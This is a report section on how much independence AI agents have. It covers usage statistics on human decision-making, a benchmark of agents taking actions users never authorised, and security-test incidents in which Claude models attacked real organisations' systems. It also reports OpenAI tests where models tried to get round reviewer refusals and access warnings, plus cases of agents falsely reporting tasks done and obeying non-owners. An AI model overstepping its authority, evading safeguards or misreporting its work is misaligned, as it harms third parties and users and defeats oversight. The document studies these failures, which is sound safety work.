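The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper limit. Anthropic checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but sometimes found involvement where there was none. Irreversible calls made up only 0.8% of the sample, but that is about 8,000 calls. If they occurred at random, a job with 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰), though in practice they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work.

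All of these figures come from one company, Anthropic, whose own model classified the data and whose privacy rules prevent people from inspecting most of it. Nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering, where a user can test the result. The sample is made up of calls rather than jobs, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times has much more influence on the figures than one that sends a single message. Anthropic also can't see whether a customer reviews the agent's work later, or whether a trade that Claude orders takes place in a real market or a simulated one.

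### Deciding what to do and how to do it

A turn can last a long time without involving any important choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions are about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, while execution decisions are about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

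On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. For example, a shop owner might decide that the website needs a returns page and that it is finished when a test order goes through, while Claude Code chooses the files and writes the code. Every decision counts equally in these percentages, although one decision about the goal can matter more than 20 about the code.

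In Claude Code, each message from a user led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. The average depended on how people used it. It was eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. By contrast, many developers in the survey by Pan and colleagues had built a limit of about ten steps into their products.

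Agents took more actions per message when users knew more about the subject, with about five in sessions with apparent novices and about 12 in those with apparent experts. Much of that gap seems to come from differences in what the two groups work on. After the researchers adjusted for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the model family and the month, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 40% more from novice to expert. An expert can probably specify a longer piece of work in one message, so the agent has less reason to stop. On this evidence, longer independent runs can go together with clearer human direction.

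Anthropic left out sessions that ran without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity. The 70% figure therefore covers only sessions in which a user was there to make decisions. An agent that runs on a nightly schedule may make a much larger share of the decisions, or hardly any if its instructions are detailed enough.

### Doing more than the user authorised

Agents can also make decisions that people meant to keep for themselves. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions the user has not authorised. In one task, the agent is allowed to read a programming forum to diagnose an error, but posting the user's confidential code there exceeds its authority, even if the agent then reports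 the correct fix.

The test environment did not block the unauthorised actions, and every task could be completed without them. The agent could ask a simulated user for permission at any time, and the user refused any proposed action outside the agent's authority. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs.

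Agents performed at least one of the listed actions in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both with high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. A model's rate could also vary with the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

Across the 24 combinations, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between how often agents completed tasks and how often they exceeded their authority. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, as agents exceeded their authority at a rate of 19.3% with low effort and 19.1% with high effort. According to SmarterArticles, GPT-5.6 Sol did better with more reasoning in all three harnesses, while Claude Sonnet 5 did worse in all three.

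The researchers also compared pairs of tasks that differed in one respect. Ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or tempting material close to the task, led agents to exceed their authority in 23.5% of runs. Malicious instructions hidden in the environment did so in 17.6%. Developers train models specifically to resist hidden instructions, which may explain the difference. Agents exceeded their authority in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorised action would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not, but this difference was not significant overall.

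Agents that consulted the user before completing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work. This doesn't prove that asking helped, because a generally more careful model may both ask more and stay within its instructions. But the simulated user refused unauthorised proposals, so asking could have directly prevented some unauthorised actions.

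The rate at which agents exceeded their authority in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is more useful for comparing models and conditions than for predicting how often an ordinary user will have this problem. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from cases in which agents were already known to have exceeded their authority, and many everyday tasks lack the conditions that led to those violations. They therefore go too far in writing that someone who delegates five tasks can expect a violation in one of them. The benchmark could also miss some violations, because it counts only the actions listed in advance.

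In the two-week study by Shapira and colleagues, agents sometimes followed instructions from people who were not their owners and had no right to give them. Agents also disclosed sensitive information and could be deceived about who their owner was. In several cases an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. The participants were trying to make the agents fail, and a single success was enough to demonstrate a weakness, so the study doesn't show how common such failures are.

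### Exercises that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 runs, and Anthropic later found a fourth. The incidents involved seven runs in all.

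In each run, Anthropic asked a Claude model to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional company's computer. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake let the model reach the internet. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look for the text, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

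In July, Anthropic described the incidents as mainly operational failures. The models had false information about their surroundings and had been told to attack something as part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic revised this view and also faulted the models' behaviour. The models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

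The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which put harmful software on a public repository, from which 15 real systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. To test how much its behaviour depended on that belief, the researchers restarted the run from various points with altered evidence. Stronger signs of a real environment made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the same model, shown individual tool results without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system.

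The other models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional company's name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so the first result may have been chance.

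Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued a goal beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide its actions. People had chosen the goal, and the models misjudged which means and targets it allowed. A mistake in execution can therefore be very serious even when a person has made all the important planning decisions.

Only seven runs were involved, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further incidents of similar severity. But few ordinary tasks combine an instruction to attack with false information about the surroundings, so the low count is weak evidence of how the models would behave in such a situation. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet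 during a security test. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test, so a configuration mistake can't explain that incident.

### Whether newer models keep within their limits

Both companies built new tests after the incidents. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the researchers don't know how far the result applies to real systems.

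OpenAI chose very difficult security exercises in which the model had to find hidden text, and planted a second copy of that text on a server that was part of the test equipment. The model could get this copy with much less effort, but only by attacking something outside its task. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort and again 0% for Astra, which solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time.

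This test covers one kind of temptation, and OpenAI itself says that the zero doesn't show Astra will respect every limit. The same document reports several other tests with different results:

| Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the planted server | 48–55% | 0% |
| Tries to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tries to get round a warning such as "access denied" | 64% | 19% |
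| Causes an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Gets a severe flag on a simulated internal coding task | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better in every row, so the improvement doesn't depend on one test. The rows also show how much the rate depends on the situation. OpenAI designed most of these tests to provoke bad behaviour, but based the last one on its employees' ordinary coding tasks.

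The office tests also provide better evidence that asking helps. Zhang and colleagues could only compare runs in which agents happened to ask with runs in which they didn't, whereas OpenAI added instructions on when to seek approval. With those instructions, Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%.

For the coding tasks, OpenAI took 54,218 past conversations between employees and Codex and had each model continue them with simulated tools. A monitoring model then flagged bad behaviour, rating it severe if a reasonable user would not expect the action and would strongly object to it. Astra received 34 severe flags, or about one in 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. In one Astra case, the user asked for an hourly helper to repair failing tests. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions,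 although the job required much less.

Some of the difference between the models may come from the monitoring, because the monitor relied partly on their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that the model suspected a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain the gap.

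The UK AI Security Institute reached a less favourable result with a different test. It gave Astra simulated security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. As in the earlier study of coding agents, clear limits greatly reduced overstepping but did not eliminate it.

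The institute notes that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of danger in the real world. The Claude incidents show that models can misjudge whether they are in a simulation.

### Where the initiative comes from

An agent that posts a message at three in the morning appears to act on its own initiative, even if its owner wrote the message the evening before, set a schedule or told the agent to post whenever a certain topic came up. The harness would execute the same tool call in each case, and readers would see only the message.

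Shapira and colleagues ran the agents themselves, so they could see more. People started most of the agents' actions and gave most of the general direction. When scheduled tasks failed to run, people often restarted them or told the agent to check its email. The researchers found that getting an agent to behave autonomously was rather like traditional programming, except that they wrote the instructions in ordinary language.

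Setting up the agents also took a lot of human work. People installed missing software, helped with the email accounts and sometimes brought in a separate coding agent to make repairs. There were exceptions, such as an agent that set up an entire email service over several hours after someone gave it that goal. It did much of the problem-solving itself, comparing providers, finding the right tools and correcting its own false assumptions.

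Human direction can also be hard to see in usage data. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy of tool calls from 1 to 10, with higher scores for agents that appeared to operate independently. Routine checks that a computer system was still working averaged 8.0, and automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6. Nobody directs these actions as they happen, but a person has usually scheduled them in advance, and an ordinary script could do much of the same work. The score is therefore a better measure of whether a person is present than of who decided on the action.

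The same problem affects Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that, according to Shapira and colleagues, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening. That number doesn't show how many agents act without prompting. A lively discussion could consist largely of posts that owners requested, or it could develop without requests if agents read one another's posts on a schedule and reply. To tell which happened, researchers would need not only the posts but also the owners' prompts, the agents' standing instructions and the times at which each harness called its model.
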